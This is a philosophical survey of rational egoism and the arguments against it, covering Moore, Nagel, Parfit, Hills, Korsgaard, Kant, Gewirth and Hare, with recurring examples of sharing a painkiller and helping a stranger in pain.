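To decide whether the egoist can block the argument by saying that her happiness is good "for her", Moore went through what those words might mean. If they mean that the happiness will belong to her alone, then it must be good that she alone should have it. If they mean that she wants it, she may be wrong to want it. If they mean that it is fitting for her in particular to aim at it, Moore thought that whatever is fitting is good absolutely. If they mean that she will do the most good by looking after herself, she is not an egoist about ends. Moore also rejected Sidgwick's hope that God might reconcile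 duty and interest, because he thought that egoism was a contradiction and that no change in the facts could remove it.

Few philosophers have accepted the proof. Prichard pointed out that the egoist tells people to aim at their own happiness, not their own *goodness*. She can deny premise 2 by saying that they ought to aim at their happiness whether or not it is good in itself. That claim implies nothing about anybody else's duty.

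Broad's reply in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942) is more surprising, because he lets the egoist keep the word "good" and rejects premise 3. She can admit that the stranger's relief would be exactly as good as hers, but hold that each person's duty is to produce good experiences in themselves, even if other people's would be equally good. On her view there are "as many ultimate ends as there are agents". This view is coherent, though it conflicts with Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being must aim at good generally. Broad noticed that an argument like Moore's would also make pure altruism, the view that each of us has duties only to other people, self-contradictory, and nobody supposes that the pure altruist is talking nonsense.

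Elsewhere, Broad compared the egoist to deontologists, who also deny that we must always produce the most good. The comparison shows that her view is consistent, but it does less to make it believable. A deontologist thinks that a promise can outweigh a greater good, but the egoist has to give the goodness of the stranger's relief no weight at all. It is strange to call something good and deny that this gives you any reason to bring it about.

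The egoist avoids the strangeness if she takes *good for* as basic, as J. L. Mackie and Michael Smith suggested. We can understand that a late equalizer is good for one of the teams without first supposing that it is good, period, and that its goodness belongs to that team. If welfare is like that, the stranger's relief is good for him and yours is good for you, and each gives a reason only to the person it is good for. Moore would still ask why a good should give reasons to only one person, but he would no longer be accusing the egoist of a contradiction.

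The egoist also does not contradict herself when she gives conflicting advice to different people. She thinks that you ought to keep the only dose and that the stranger, if he knew about it, ought to get it from you. You cannot both succeed, but she has no view about which outcome would be better overall. In the same way, a tennis coach can tell two pupils who are playing each other to try to win.

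### Blue eyes

A consistent principle can still be arbitrary. Suppose Colin thinks that he ought to maximize the welfare of blue-eyed people and give no weight to anyone else's. We would ask him what is special about blue eyes, and if he had no answer we would dismiss the principle. The egoist gives weight only to her own welfare, so she seems to need an answer too. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, thinks that she has none, because no fact about oneself justifies leaving everyone else out of one's ultimate end.

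She does not escape the charge by expecting everyone else to put themselves first as well. Colin could amend his principle so that each person ought to serve those who share their eye colour, and it would be just as silly even though it treated everyone alike.

The egoist might appeal to what she wants. Someone who likes anchovies and hates broccoli has a good reason to buy the anchovies, and most people like being well off. But Colin may be very fond of blue-eyed people, and we would not accept that as a justification for favouring them. Some people also care little about their own welfare, and this defence would give them no reason to start. It therefore supports the instrumental theory better than it supports egoism.

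Her better reply is that some distinctions need no defence, and that we can recognise them by noticing where people stop asking for one. We are puzzled by the reason "because they have blue eyes" but not by "because it will make me better off". That is true if someone asks why you are taking the drug. But if the stranger asks why *you* should have it when he could, that reason is no answer, since the drug would make him better off too, by five hours where you would gain three.

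The egoist could object that having blue eyes is a quality, whereas being yourself is a relation you have to exactly one person. Relations do seem to matter, since nobody thinks it arbitrary for a mother to feed her own child first. But if being someone's mother can matter, the egoist has to explain why only the relation you have to yourself gives you reasons. She also cannot rely on the mother's example while denying that the child's hunger is itself any reason to feed him. The charge of arbitrariness is therefore stronger against the claim that only your own welfare counts than against the claim that it counts for more than other people's.

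### The drowning child

Sidgwick thought egoism had not been refuted, but within a generation or so philosophers had largely stopped defending it and rarely attacked it. Shaver thinks the best explanation is the objection, which Prichard made central and Ewing stated best, that the egoist is wrong about what our reasons are. In Ewing's example of a drowning child, the egoist may well find that a rescue would benefit you, perhaps through a reward or the parents' gratitude. Rescuing children might even benefit the rescuer every time. But most of us think the child's danger is already a reason to help, before anyone works out what you would gain.

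Philosophers since Plato have tried to show that duty and self-interest never really conflict. Prichard thought that even a successful proof would be irrelevant. We believe we ought to keep a promise because we made it, and showing that keeping it is in our interest does nothing to support that belief.

Prichard overstated his case by treating every "ought" as a moral one. He suggested that if you are unwilling to get up in the morning, the thought of some large gain from getting up may make you less unwilling, but it will not make you think that getting up is your duty. An egoist can agree, because her claim is about what you have reason to do, and the gain is plainly a reason to get up. Ewing avoided this mistake by accepting that your own happiness gives you good reasons and denying only that it gives you all of them. He argued that the goodness of one's own pleasure is no more evident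 than the wrongness of an act that hurts somebody else on purpose and for no need, even if the person who does it loses nothing.

Kraut describes a more attractive form of egoism, an ancient one on which a person's good consists largely or entirely in acting virtuously. Someone who believed this would rescue the child, but for the sake of her own virtue. Ewing objected by asking whether a man who judged every act by its effect on his own character would not be "a prig rather than a saint".

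Ewing also thought that egoists reach appalling verdicts. On their view, a dying man ought to take revenge if that last act would make him happiest. An egoist might reply that revenge is never as satisfying as people expect. The objection about reasons is harder to answer this way, because it applies even if the egoist gets every verdict right.

Shaver admits that the objection cannot persuade someone who lacks the intuition behind it. But the egoist is asking the rest of us to give up something we are confident about, so she needs an argument. Historically, that argument was usually psychological egoism, the view that people can aim only at their own welfare. If that is true, there is no use telling them to aim at anything else. Broad doubted that anyone would accept ethical egoism without first accepting psychological egoism, which few philosophers now accept.

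Ewing's objection supports step 3 but nothing beyond it. Shaver calls someone a *veto egoist* if they think that an act is rational only if it is best for the person who does it. A veto egoist can agree that the stranger's pain gives you a reason to hand over the drug, but still hold that acting on it is irrational if keeping the drug would be better for you. Sidgwick's conviction that it is irrational to sacrifice one's happiness to any other end is compatible with the objection for the same reason.

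### The pension

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave a different argument against egoism. He contrasted it with the *present-aim theory*, on which you have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the aims you have now. The instrumental theory is the simplest version of this view. Egoists ask moralists why anyone should care about other people's welfare as well as their own, and a present-aim theorist can similarly ask egoists why they should care about their future welfare as well as their present aims.

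Suppose Nadia is thirty and has £1,000 to spare. All her present wishes are for herself. She could spend the money on a trip she longs to take, which would produce 10 units of welfare. She could pay it into a pension, which would produce 25. She has no wish for a pension now, but she knows she will want it badly at seventy and that her life as a whole would go better for it. Or she could pay for a stranger's operation, which would produce 60.

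| View | What Nadia ought to choose | Does it matter who benefits? | Does it matter when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | the operation | no | no |
| Rational egoism | the pension | yes | no |
| Present-aim theory | the trip | yes | yes |

Nadia is about to book the trip when an egoist tries to talk her out of it. He tells her that the pension's 25 is more than the trip's 10, and that it makes no difference when a good comes. Nadia answers that if only the amount matters, the pension does beat the trip, but the operation beats the pension, and he ought to be a utilitarian. He replies that the operation would benefit somebody else, and that a person's reasons depend on who she is. Nadia says they may equally depend on *when* she is choosing. If the stranger's wanting an operation gives her no reason to pay for it, because the want is not hers, she doesn't see why a want she will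 have in forty years gives her a reason, when it is not hers now.

In *Rationality and time*, the part of the book that contains this argument, Parfit concludes more generally that a moralist can turn any argument the egoist makes against Nadia back on him, and that Nadia can do the same with any argument he makes against the moralist.

The egoist will naturally reply that the woman of seventy will still be Nadia, who will enjoy the pension but get nothing back from the stranger's operation. Parfit argues separately, from the nature of personal identity, that being the same person matters less than this reply requires. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, thinks that the egoist does not even need this reply. Adams does not find the self-interest theory plausible himself, but he thinks that people who do just find that differences between persons matter in a way that differences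 between times do not. On his view they need no further argument for this, just as Parfit needs none for thinking that pain is rationally important and the smell of eucalyptus is not.

Adams is right that the egoist can stand his ground, but he then loses an advantage over the moralist. Egoists like to present their theory as everyone's starting point, so that the moralist, who asks for more, has to do the explaining. But Nadia asks for less than the egoist, so by the same reasoning he has to justify his view to her. If he may tell her without argument that she ought to care about her old age, then other people may also appeal to what seems plainly true to them, including that a stranger's agony matters.

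The present-aim theory, which bases a person's reasons on his present desires, also faces a problem. Hume held that it is not contrary to reason for someone to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his own finger. On the simplest version of the theory, someone with that preference and no competing desires would have most reason to act on it if he could. A *deliberative* version counts only the desires he would have if he knew the facts and thought clearly, but Parfit pointed out that this preference might survive. He favoured a *critical* version, on which some desires are irrational in themselves, such as wanting, for no further reason, to be in great pain at some future time.

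The critical version also allows that there may be desires a rational person must have. Parfit mentioned concern for the needs of others as a candidate and left the question open. If rationality requires that concern, the indifferent agent has a reason to help the man on the station floor even though she doesn't want to. The pension argument doesn't show that rationality requires it. It weakens the egoist's claim to be the sensible default, but someone who accepts only the simplest version of Nadia's theory can still walk past him.

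### Relying on a premise that the egoist rejects

Hills's *The Beloved Self* (2010) is about what the rest of us may conclude if no argument can persuade an egoist. Hills distinguishes two ways of vindicating morality, as Cummiskey (2012) explains in a review of the book. An *ambitious* vindication is a valid argument that egoism is false, from premises an egoist would accept. A *modest* one starts from premises that a defender of common-sense morality accepts and an egoist does not.

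Hills thinks the ambitious attempts fail. According to McHugh, in another review of *The Beloved Self*, she holds that philosophers who call egoism incoherent rely on theories of practical reason that beg the question against it. To show this, she builds egoistic versions of her opponents' own theories. Her Kantian egoist, for example, replaces the principle that you must always treat humanity as an end with the principle that you must always treat the humanity *in your own person* as an end.

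Hills starts from a modest premise, that I have a reason to help whether or not it serves my interests. She allows this premise provided that I have not inferred it from the falsity of egoism. But the egoist, who may be as clever and well-informed as I am, denies it. If you and an equally careful friend add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, neither of you should remain sure, and it seems that the moralist and the egoist should likewise suspend judgement.

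Hills replies that the moralist and the egoist are after different things. The moralist wants moral *understanding*, which includes grasping for herself why an act is right. An expert could teach her *that* it is right, but she would not then understand why. Since understanding has to come from her own judgement, she need not give up her belief when an equal disagrees. The egoist claims only knowledge, and someone who is after knowledge should suspend judgement when an equal disagrees, so he ought to give up his belief.

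This argument is ingenious, but it is hard to believe that the difference in aims can support it. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that if a machine gave infallible moral answers, a person who cared about doing right ought to use it, even if that meant not working things out for herself. Cummiskey adds that many religious traditions ask believers to defer to teachers and scholars, and that consequentialists care about understanding only as a means to doing good. He also doubts that Hills can deny the same privilege to her Kantian egoist, who has as much reason as any Kantian to care about grasping reasons for himself. Finally, he asks how the moralist can claim to understand the authority of morality when Hills argues in two parts of her book that nobody has established it.

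Shaver's simpler defence is that egoists are rare, and Hills herself grants that the occasional dissenter does not oblige anyone to suspend judgement. Egoists who were led to their view by psychological egoism may also not count as equals on this question, because that is a bad argument. Hills objects that even people who agree about helping those in need disagree about why. A utilitarian thinks that helping maximizes happiness, and a Kantian thinks that nobody could will a universal law of not helping. Shaver answers that both still think that it would be bad if the person in need died, and that this is part of the reason to help. If he is right, a passenger who stops for the man on the station floor because the man is in pain can go on thinking that she has a good reason, even if she knows of no argument that would persuade an egoist to stop too.

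## Nagel's argument from being one person among others equally real

Thomas Nagel once thought he had an argument that should persuade an egoist. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he held that altruism is a rational requirement on action, much as there are rational requirements on thought. He counted ordinary acts as altruism. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes his examples, which include telling someone that he has a flat tyre or a wasp on his hamburger. You mention the wasp because the man is about to be stung. Nagel thought this fact could move you directly, without any desire to help him, and he rejected the idea that some interest of yours must supply the impulse just because you are the one acting.

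### The man on your foot

Suppose you are standing on a stranger's foot in a crowded train. He has gout, he has asked you to move, and you stay where you are because it amuses you. He says, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He might be warning you that someone will do it to you, or hoping that you will imagine the pain and feel sorry for him.

Nagel saw more in the question, as Korsgaard (1993) explains in *The Reasons We Can Share*. If someone stood on your foot, you would resent it as well as dislike it. You wouldn't resent a branch that fell on your foot, because you resent someone only if you think he had a reason to get off and ignored it. You think that reason was simply that it hurt you. But to him you are just some person, so you are treating your pain as a reason for him merely because it is a person's pain. By the same standard, a stranger's pain is a reason for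 you.

An egoist can reply that she would not feel resentment, or that she would regard the feeling as a mistake. If a man stood on her foot, she would push him off, but she would not think he had overlooked any reason to move, except perhaps the risk of being pushed. This position is consistent, but hardly anyone lives by it. Most people who say they owe strangers nothing are quick to complain when strangers treat them the same way, so the question shows that they are inconsistent.

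Alternatively, each person might have only an agent-relative reason not to hurt people *herself*, and you might resent the man for ignoring it. Korsgaard objects that if the reason belonged only to him, like a person's reason to climb Kilimanjaro, you might think him irrational for ignoring it, but you would have no complaint. However, the reason to keep a promise is agent-relative too, and the person you promised can complain if you break it. Her objection does show that you have a stake in other people's reasons not to hurt you. It does not show that a third passenger has a reason to pull the man off, or that anyone has a reason to help someone with a kidney stone, whom nobody is hurting. Those conclusions require a further claim, which Korsgaard makes, that we resent people who are indifferent to our plight in much the same way as we resent people who hurt us.

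### The argument step by step

Nagel's main argument extends an account of prudence and does not depend on how anyone feels. If your train leaves at six tomorrow morning, you will have a reason at six to be on the platform, and you think this gives you a reason to set your alarm tonight. On Nagel's account, you think so because you regard the present as one time among others that are equally real. Someone who gave weight to a reason only once its time had come would be cut off from her own future. She could say, "I have a reason to be there at six," and be no more inclined to set the alarm.

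Nagel then makes the same move with persons in place of times:

1. You are one person among others who are equally real.
2. If you really see yourself that way, you can take everything you believe about your own situation and restate it from the *impersonal standpoint*, from which you are merely someone, without losing any of its content.
3. When you judge that you have a reason to do something, you accept a justification for doing it or wanting it, and this can be enough to move you.
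4. So when you make the same judgement about yourself from the impersonal standpoint, you must also accept a justification for doing or wanting something.
5. If the reason is purely agent-relative, you do not. You accept a justification only when you add that the person in question is you.
6. So if you act on purely agent-relative reasons, you cannot fit together your view of yourself as "I" and your view of yourself as someone.
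7. So the only acceptable reasons are agent-neutral ones.

To illustrate premise 5, Nagel imagines a man who is about to step on the gouty toes of one T. N. Anyone can judge that T. N. has a reason to move his foot. An egoist has to say that this judgement can't move him by itself, but only when he adds, "I am T. N." Nagel calls this split between the two standpoints *dissociation*. He regards it as a practical form of *solipsism*, the view that only one's own mind is real, because the egoist may believe that other people have minds but accepts justifications only from his own standpoint.

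If the argument worked, it would refute much more than egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would also rule out reasons arising from special relationships and, arguably, the reasons behind rules such as the one against lying. You could still have a reason to call an ambulance for your brother, but it could not rest ultimately on his being *your* brother.

### What the egoist can accept

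The egoist accepts premise 1. She believes that the other passengers exist and that their pain hurts them as much as hers hurts her. Piper adds that someone might sympathize deeply with other people, and have a strong sense of their reality, without ever thinking of herself as one of the "someones" to whom a general judgement applies. That person lacks the impersonal concern that Nagel wanted to establish, but it would be absurd to call her a solipsist.

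She can accept premise 2 as well. Her principle is that each person has a reason to relieve his or her own pain. It applies to T. N., to the man standing on him and to her, and she can state it without saying which of them she is. But it gives nobody a reason to relieve anyone else's pain.

The problem is premise 4. Suppose a guard announces that passengers for the next station must get out from the front four carriages. You accept the announcement completely, but do nothing until you notice that you are in the fifth. Nobody would say that you had a divided view of yourself. Similarly, when the egoist judges that T. N. has a reason to move his foot, she accepts a justification for *T. N.'s* moving it. If she then discovers that she is T. N., she moves her foot, with the justification she had already accepted.

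Nagel could answer that a justification can be for *wanting* something as well as for doing it. If the other passengers really accepted that T. N. was justified in moving his foot, they would want it out of the way, even if only he could move it. The egoist doesn't care either way, and can treat T. N.'s reason as the chess player treats her opponent's reason to castle. Nagel and the egoist disagree precisely about whether recognising another person's reason commits you to wanting him to act on it. If it does, his pain already gives you some reason for concern, which is step 3.

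So the motivational premise does assume what Nagel set out to prove. The assumption is easy to miss because the premise seems obvious in the first person. It would be odd to judge that you have a good reason to get off the train and not be at all inclined to. This might be because judgements about reasons always involve accepting a justification for wanting the act done, whoever's reason it is, or it might be because the reason is yours. First-person cases fit both explanations. The comparison with prudence doesn't settle the matter either, because the egoist can give her usual reply, that the woman on the platform at six will be her.

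A failure to be moved would not show that she thinks other people are unreal either, since a smoker can light another cigarette without thinking that her lungs are unreal.

Nagel gave up the argument after Nicholas Sturgeon criticised it in *Altruism, solipsism, and the objectivity of reasons* (1974). Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, calls this criticism decisive. According to Thomas, Nagel had tried to prove his conclusion from the ways we can express claims about reasons personally and impersonally, and Sturgeon showed how weak a basis that was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument ingenious and suggests that Nagel may have dropped it too early.

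Piper objects that the argument proves too much. If judging that there is an agent-neutral reason always means accepting a justification for acting on it, it is hard to see how an agent-relative reason could ever outweigh it, so altruism would always be required. Nagel can partly answer this because he described reasons as *prima facie*, which means something else could outweigh the stranger's pain. But on his theory, whatever outweighs it would also have to be a reason for everyone, so your own pain could count only as somebody's pain, not because it is yours.

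### An attempt to revive it

Thomas tries to save the conclusion without relying on claims about language. He imagines an all-knowing being who controls what everyone does. The being knows that two people, A and B, are equally real, and it has no reason to make A favour his own interests over B's. It then enters A's mind and thinks, "I am A, so A's happiness is mine." Thomas argues that the being has learned nothing, because it already knew that A feels like A, and that without a new fact nothing could give A a reason to put himself first.

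I doubt that finding out who you are teaches you nothing. Suppose several hikers are crossing a minefield, and one of them has a perfect map of every mine and every hiker. She knows that the hiker in the north-east corner is one step from a mine, but not that she is that hiker. When she finds out, she learns something very relevant to where she puts her foot. Nagel could say that an impartial being would have wanted that hiker to stop anyway. That is true, but it only shows what an impartial being would want. The egoist never claimed that someone with no particular point of view would recognize her reasons.

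The argument has a further gap, which Thomas comes close to acknowledging. He distinguishes having a reason to promote everyone's interests equally from having no reason to treat them unequally, and tries to establish the second. Someone with no reason to prefer A to B might help both or leave both in pain. Even if the argument succeeded, it would take away the egoist's reason to favour herself without giving her any reason to call an ambulance.

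Powell, however, argues in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that any argument of this kind must fail. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several arguments from Nagel's writings and concludes that all but one "fail utterly". The exception is the argument that when I attend to my own pain, I seem to find a reason to end it that has nothing to do with its being mine. Rachels thinks this gives us some grounds for rejecting egoism. But the argument is about what pain is like, and a person could accept it without any theory about the two standpoints.

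### Nagel's retreat

Korsgaard traces how Nagel backed away from his conclusion in stages. In a postscript to *The Possibility of Altruism*, he wrote that the argument showed only that an agent-neutral reason *corresponds to* every agent-relative one, and that the original agent-relative reason might "retain some independent force".

The difference matters in the case of the single painkiller, where you face three hours of pain without it and the stranger faces five. On the original view, you have more reason to give it to him, because his pain would last two hours longer. On the revised view, his pain still gives you a reason, and yours gives everyone a reason, but you may have an additional reason to relieve your own pain because it is yours. If that additional reason outweighs his two extra hours of pain, you have most reason to keep the drug. The postscript does not say how strong the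 additional reason is.

By the time he wrote *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel thought some agent-relative reasons have no agent-neutral counterpart. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do it, although nobody else has a reason to help him. Korsgaard thinks Bernard Williams's criticism of utilitarianism influenced this change. Williams had argued that people's commitments to particular projects and people give them reasons to care about their own lives, and that a strictly impartial theory leaves too little room for those commitments. *Going Nowhere* (1990), a discussion of Nagel's later book, notes that in 1970 Nagel had not yet made a place for the personal point of view.

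Nagel did not count pain among the exceptions. He still believed that everyone has a reason to relieve it, but by then he relied mainly on the claim that suffering is simply bad, not just bad for the sufferer.

Rego (2023), in *Altruísmo e Racionalidade Prática na Filosofia de Thomas Nagel*, defends concern for others as a condition of acting rationally, but he doesn't try to absorb the personal standpoint into the impersonal one. He thinks a person is capable of both and may have to live with the tension between them. This view is easier to believe than the original argument, but it gives up that argument's objection to the egoist, since it allows a person to be rational even when the two standpoints do not fully agree.

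### A value that we discover or a value that we share

If the argument had worked, a stranger's pain would give everyone a reason. Korsgaard points out that this could mean two things.

On the reading Korsgaard calls *Objective Realism*, the badness of pain is a fact that we discover. It gives all of us reasons, and it would exist even if nobody could respond to it. On the other reading, *Intersubjectivism*, pain is first of all bad *for* the person who has it, and it becomes a reason for the rest of us because we regard one another in a way that leads us to share each other's ends. She thinks the 1970 argument is compatible with Intersubjectivism, although Nagel himself mostly seems to have meant Objective Realism.

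The two readings have different consequences for adding up welfare. Suppose you have one dose of the painkiller. You can give it all to a man who would otherwise suffer for five hours, or divide it between two women who would each otherwise suffer for three.

| | Man | First woman | Second woman | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He gets the whole dose | none | 3 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| The women share it | 5 hours | none | none | 5 hours |

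If each hour of pain is simply bad, it is natural to think that six hours are worse than five and that you should divide the dose. If pain is bad because it is bad for someone, there is nobody for whom all six hours are bad, since each woman has three, while the man would have five. Korsgaard therefore thinks it natural to reject step 5 on the second reading, and she rejects it herself. Mill had taken the opposite view in his letter to Henry Jones. Korsgaard allows that other combinations are logically possible, but a person who believed that we share the badness of pain and still added it up would need a separate argument for doing so.

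Korsgaard prefers the second reading partly because it requires no values that exist apart from people. She also thinks that a belief in such values could not explain our confidence that pain matters, since we would believe in them only because we were already confident. But if values come from relations between people, they might come from friendship, marriage or membership of a community, and it is not obvious why they should extend to strangers. She answers that all human interaction is personal, so even the man on the train, by asking how you would like it, makes a claim on you as one person on another. He objects to being *used* as well as to being hurt, and you could not agree to be used that way yourself.

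In a note, Korsgaard concedes that this explains what follows from recognising someone as a person, but not why you must recognise him as one. She later tried to fill the gap by arguing that reasons are public by their nature. Without some such argument, an indifferent agent who understands that the man is a person but does not think this gives him any claim on her has made no mistake that Korsgaard can identify.

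### How far resentment goes

The appeal to resentment is more modest than Nagel's proof, and it has held up better. If you were the one on the station floor with a kidney stone, you would probably resent a passenger who saw you, understood, and stepped around you to avoid waiting half an hour for the next train. In resenting her, you suppose that your pain gave her a reason to stop. Unless you can point to something special about yourself, you have to accept that a stranger's pain gives you a reason too. This supports step 3, but only for people who would feel the resentment and stand by it. The indifferent agent can avoid the conclusion by accepting that nobody would owe her anything either.

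The same test gives much less support to step 4. If the passenger also had a kidney stone, as painful as yours, and kept her only painkiller for herself, you might wish that she had given it to you, but you would hardly resent her. Most people would not resent her even if your pain were going to last somewhat longer than hers. If resentment shows which reasons we expect others to act on, then we expect strangers to give our pain some weight, but not as much as their own.

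## The Kantian argument that willing anything commits you to others

The indifferent agent can escape the appeal to resentment by accepting that nobody owes her anything. Kantian philosophers look for a commitment she cannot give up so easily, because she takes it on merely by acting, as when she walks to the train to get home. If even this commits her to some claim about herself, and the same claim holds of everyone else, then she contradicts herself when she steps around the man on the station floor. She could recognize the contradiction without feeling any sympathy for him.

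An argument of this kind must at some point move from oneself to other people, and critics usually attack that step. Nagel tried to make this step by appealing to the impersonal standpoint. Kant, Alan Gewirth, R. M. Hare and Korsgaard each tried a different way.

### A world in which nobody helps

In Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a man whose own life is going well sees that other people are struggling and that he could easily help them. He thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He has no wish to rob or cheat them. He means to leave them alone and expects them to do the same. Kant argues that he may not live on that principle:

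1. You may act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. (A *maxim* is the principle on which a person acts.)
2. The man's maxim is never to help people in need.
3. He can conceive of a world in which everyone acts on that maxim.
4. He cannot will that world, because nobody in it would help him, and he may come to need help.
5. So he may not act on the maxim.

Premise 3 makes this case different from Kant's example of the lying promise. If everyone who was short of money borrowed it on a promise they did not intend to keep, nobody would believe such promises, and the liar could no longer borrow money this way. Universal indifference would not defeat itself like this, since people could live together without ever helping one another. The difficulty is in willing such a world. As Korsgaard explains, a person can will only what she can will without contradiction,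 whatever her tastes. Anyone who wills an end also wills the means to it, and the means to our ends sometimes include other people's help. A person who wills that nobody ever help anybody therefore contradicts her own will.

Kant's test is stricter than Sidgwick's principle of justice. In *Sidgwick on Practical Reason*, O'Neill (2001) says that Sidgwick took Kant to mean only that whatever is right for me is right for everyone in similar circumstances, which an egoist can accept. The comfortable man accepts it too, since he agrees that others may refuse to help him, but Kant also requires that he be able to *will* that they refuse.

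Sidgwick thought that some people could will a universal law of not helping others. One person might be so reluctant to owe anybody anything that he would endure any hardship rather than accept help. Another, strong and lucky, might work out that he would lose more than he gained from a general practice of helping. The second man is like someone who decides not to insure his house. He will be sorry if it burns down, but his decision is not contradictory.

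Kantians reply that the comfortable man has underestimated how much he needs other people. Kahn (2024), in *On a Recent Attempt to Derive Positive Duties from Kant's Formula*, quotes Barbara Herman's claim that none of us can rationally will to forgo all help, and Guus Duindam's observation that nobody would survive infancy in a world without any. Duindam is plainly right about infancy, but the comfortable man could amend his maxim so that he helps children and ignores adults. Since he is already grown up, Duindam's point doesn't stop him from willing that everyone act on the amended maxim.

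Kant describes someone like Sidgwick's independent man in the same book, *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* in Thomas Abbott's translation. This man is cold to other people's sufferings, perhaps because he bears his own with unusual patience and "supposes, or even requires, that others should have the same". Kant says that if he helps people from duty, without any inclination to, his action has the highest moral worth. That may be so if he has the duty. But if he really would rather lie on the station floor all night than trouble a stranger, it is hard to see what contradiction would show that he has it. People like this are rare, so the argument may still apply to nearly everyone.

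Kahn also objects that Kant's formula tests maxims, and at most forbids us to adopt the maxim of never helping. It does not follow that we must adopt a maxim of helping, because a person may have no maxim on the subject. Duindam tries to show that we must by asking whether we could rationally *fail* to will that everyone be beneficent. Kahn replies that if Duindam is testing a maxim of having no policy, he misses the people who have no policy without having decided on it. If he is testing the mere absence of a policy, he is no longer applying Kant's formula, which applies only to maxims. This objection protects the passenger who walks past in a daze, but not the indifferent agent, who counts other people's suffering for nothing as a matter of principle.

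Even where the argument succeeds, it supports less than impartial concern. Herman infers from it only that we must help some people sometimes, so you may walk past this particular man if you help others. It also doesn't explain very well why *his* pain should matter to you for its own sake, since the contradiction is in your own will. Another of Kant's formulas, that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, is about the man himself. Sidgwick found it puzzling. By "humanity" Kant meant our rational nature, but a man with a kidney stone wants relief because of an aversion that has nothing to do with reason, so why should respect for his reason oblige anyone to serve his aversions? A Kantian can answer that the man has *chosen* relief as his end, and that we respect a rational being by taking his choices seriously. Korsgaard develops that answer, but Gewirth tried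 to do without it.

### From "I need it" to "you ought"

Gewirth, an American philosopher, set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts from an agent who does something for a purpose, whatever it is, and speaks on her behalf:

1. I am doing this for a purpose, so I regard the purpose as good, at least by my own lights.
2. I cannot pursue any purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being.
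3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people ought at least not to take them from me. In other words, I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So every agent with purposes has it.

The first three claims are fairly safe, and someone who accepts the fourth will find it hard to avoid the sixth. If being an agent is enough to give me a right, it must be enough to give you one. Critics, including Bernard Williams, have therefore concentrated on the fourth claim. Two shipwrecked sailors might reach for a plank that will hold only one of them. Each needs the plank to live and will fight for it, but neither has to think that the other *ought* to let go.

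Gewirth defended step 4 by arguing that anyone who rejects it must accept that other people *may* take away her freedom and well-being. She would then be saying both that she must have these things and that it is all right if she does not. But the sailor does not have to say that the other man may take the plank. He can think that no rule applies, and keep hold of it. The "must" in step 3 expresses only what he needs for his own purposes. That need gives the other man no reason to do anything unless the other man already has some reason to care whether the sailor's purposes succeed. Assuming that he does means assuming step 3 of the route from self-concern to impartial concern, that one person's suffering gives another some reason to relieve it.

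Gewirth's conclusion would matter a good deal if his argument had established it. He thought that the right to well-being includes a right to be rescued from serious harm when someone can do it without a comparable sacrifice. You would have to call the ambulance, but you would not have to hand over your only painkiller, since three hours of agony for you is probably comparable to five for him.

### Prescribing for your own case

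Hare, an Oxford philosopher, relied on the logic of the word "ought". In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that a moral judgement has two features. It is *prescriptive*, so that someone who sincerely says she ought to do a thing is telling herself to do it. It is also *universalizable*, so that she commits herself to the same judgement about every case that is alike in its general features, no matter who is in it. Together they give this argument:

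1. Suppose I judge that I ought to walk past the man on the floor.
2. Then I am prescribing that people walk past in every similar case, including an imaginary one in which I am on the floor with his pain and his wishes.
3. If I fully understand what that would be like, I now want someone to stop for me in that case, as strongly as he wants it.
4. So I cannot sincerely prescribe walking past, unless I have something on the other side that I want even more.

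An egoist can easily say "it would be all right for others to do the same to me", but Hare requires that she actually favour its happening. In his example, you want to park your car where someone has left a bicycle, and the owner would mildly prefer that you did not move it. You imagine being the owner, which gives you a preference as strong as the owner's about what should happen if you were in that position. You then weigh it against your wish to park, as though both were yours, and move the bicycle if your wish to park is stronger. Hare thought that repeating this for everyone affected leads to utilitarianism, so the argument would yield both equal concern and the adding up of preferences across people.

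Premise 3 is doubtful as a general principle, because knowing how strongly you would want something does not always make you want to get it. A man who gives his car keys to a friend before a party knows how badly he will want them at midnight, but he does not want his friend to give them back. Suffering is a better case for Hare, because it is very hard to picture your own agony in full detail and not care whether it stops.

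The easier escape is at premise 1. Hare admitted that someone could avoid the argument by making no moral judgements. The indifferent agent can walk past the man without thinking that she *ought* to. A rational egoist does say that everyone ought to maximize their own welfare. But she can say it as the tennis coach tells both his pupils to try to win, without wanting each of them to succeed. Her "ought" is not a prescription in Hare's sense, and he has given her no reason to use the word his way.

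Hare also described an opposite kind of person, the fanatic. A Nazi might sincerely prescribe that he himself be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare thought, probably correctly, that such people were very rare and that few of them had imagined their own deaths clearly. But on his theory, a fanatic who had done so would not have contradicted himself.

### Humanity and public reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from a fact about the mind, that people can step back from any desire and ask whether it really gives them a reason. Her argument runs:

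1. To answer that question, a person needs a principle for choosing among her desires.
2. She gets it from a description under which she values herself, such as being a mother or a nurse. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*.
3. She can give up any particular identity, but with none at all she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. She needs one because she is human, a creature that acts on reflection. So in treating any identity as a source of reasons, she is valuing her own humanity.
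5. Reasons are public, so other people's humanity gives her reasons too.

The first three steps do not rule out selfishness. Korsgaard accepts that someone might think of herself as the steward of her own interests, and would then be an egoist. Such a person acts on a law, but one that covers only her own life. Korsgaard therefore distinguishes the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on maxims we can will as laws, from the moral law, which requires maxims that all rational beings could agree to act on together. She thinks Kant's argument about free will establishes only the categorical imperative.

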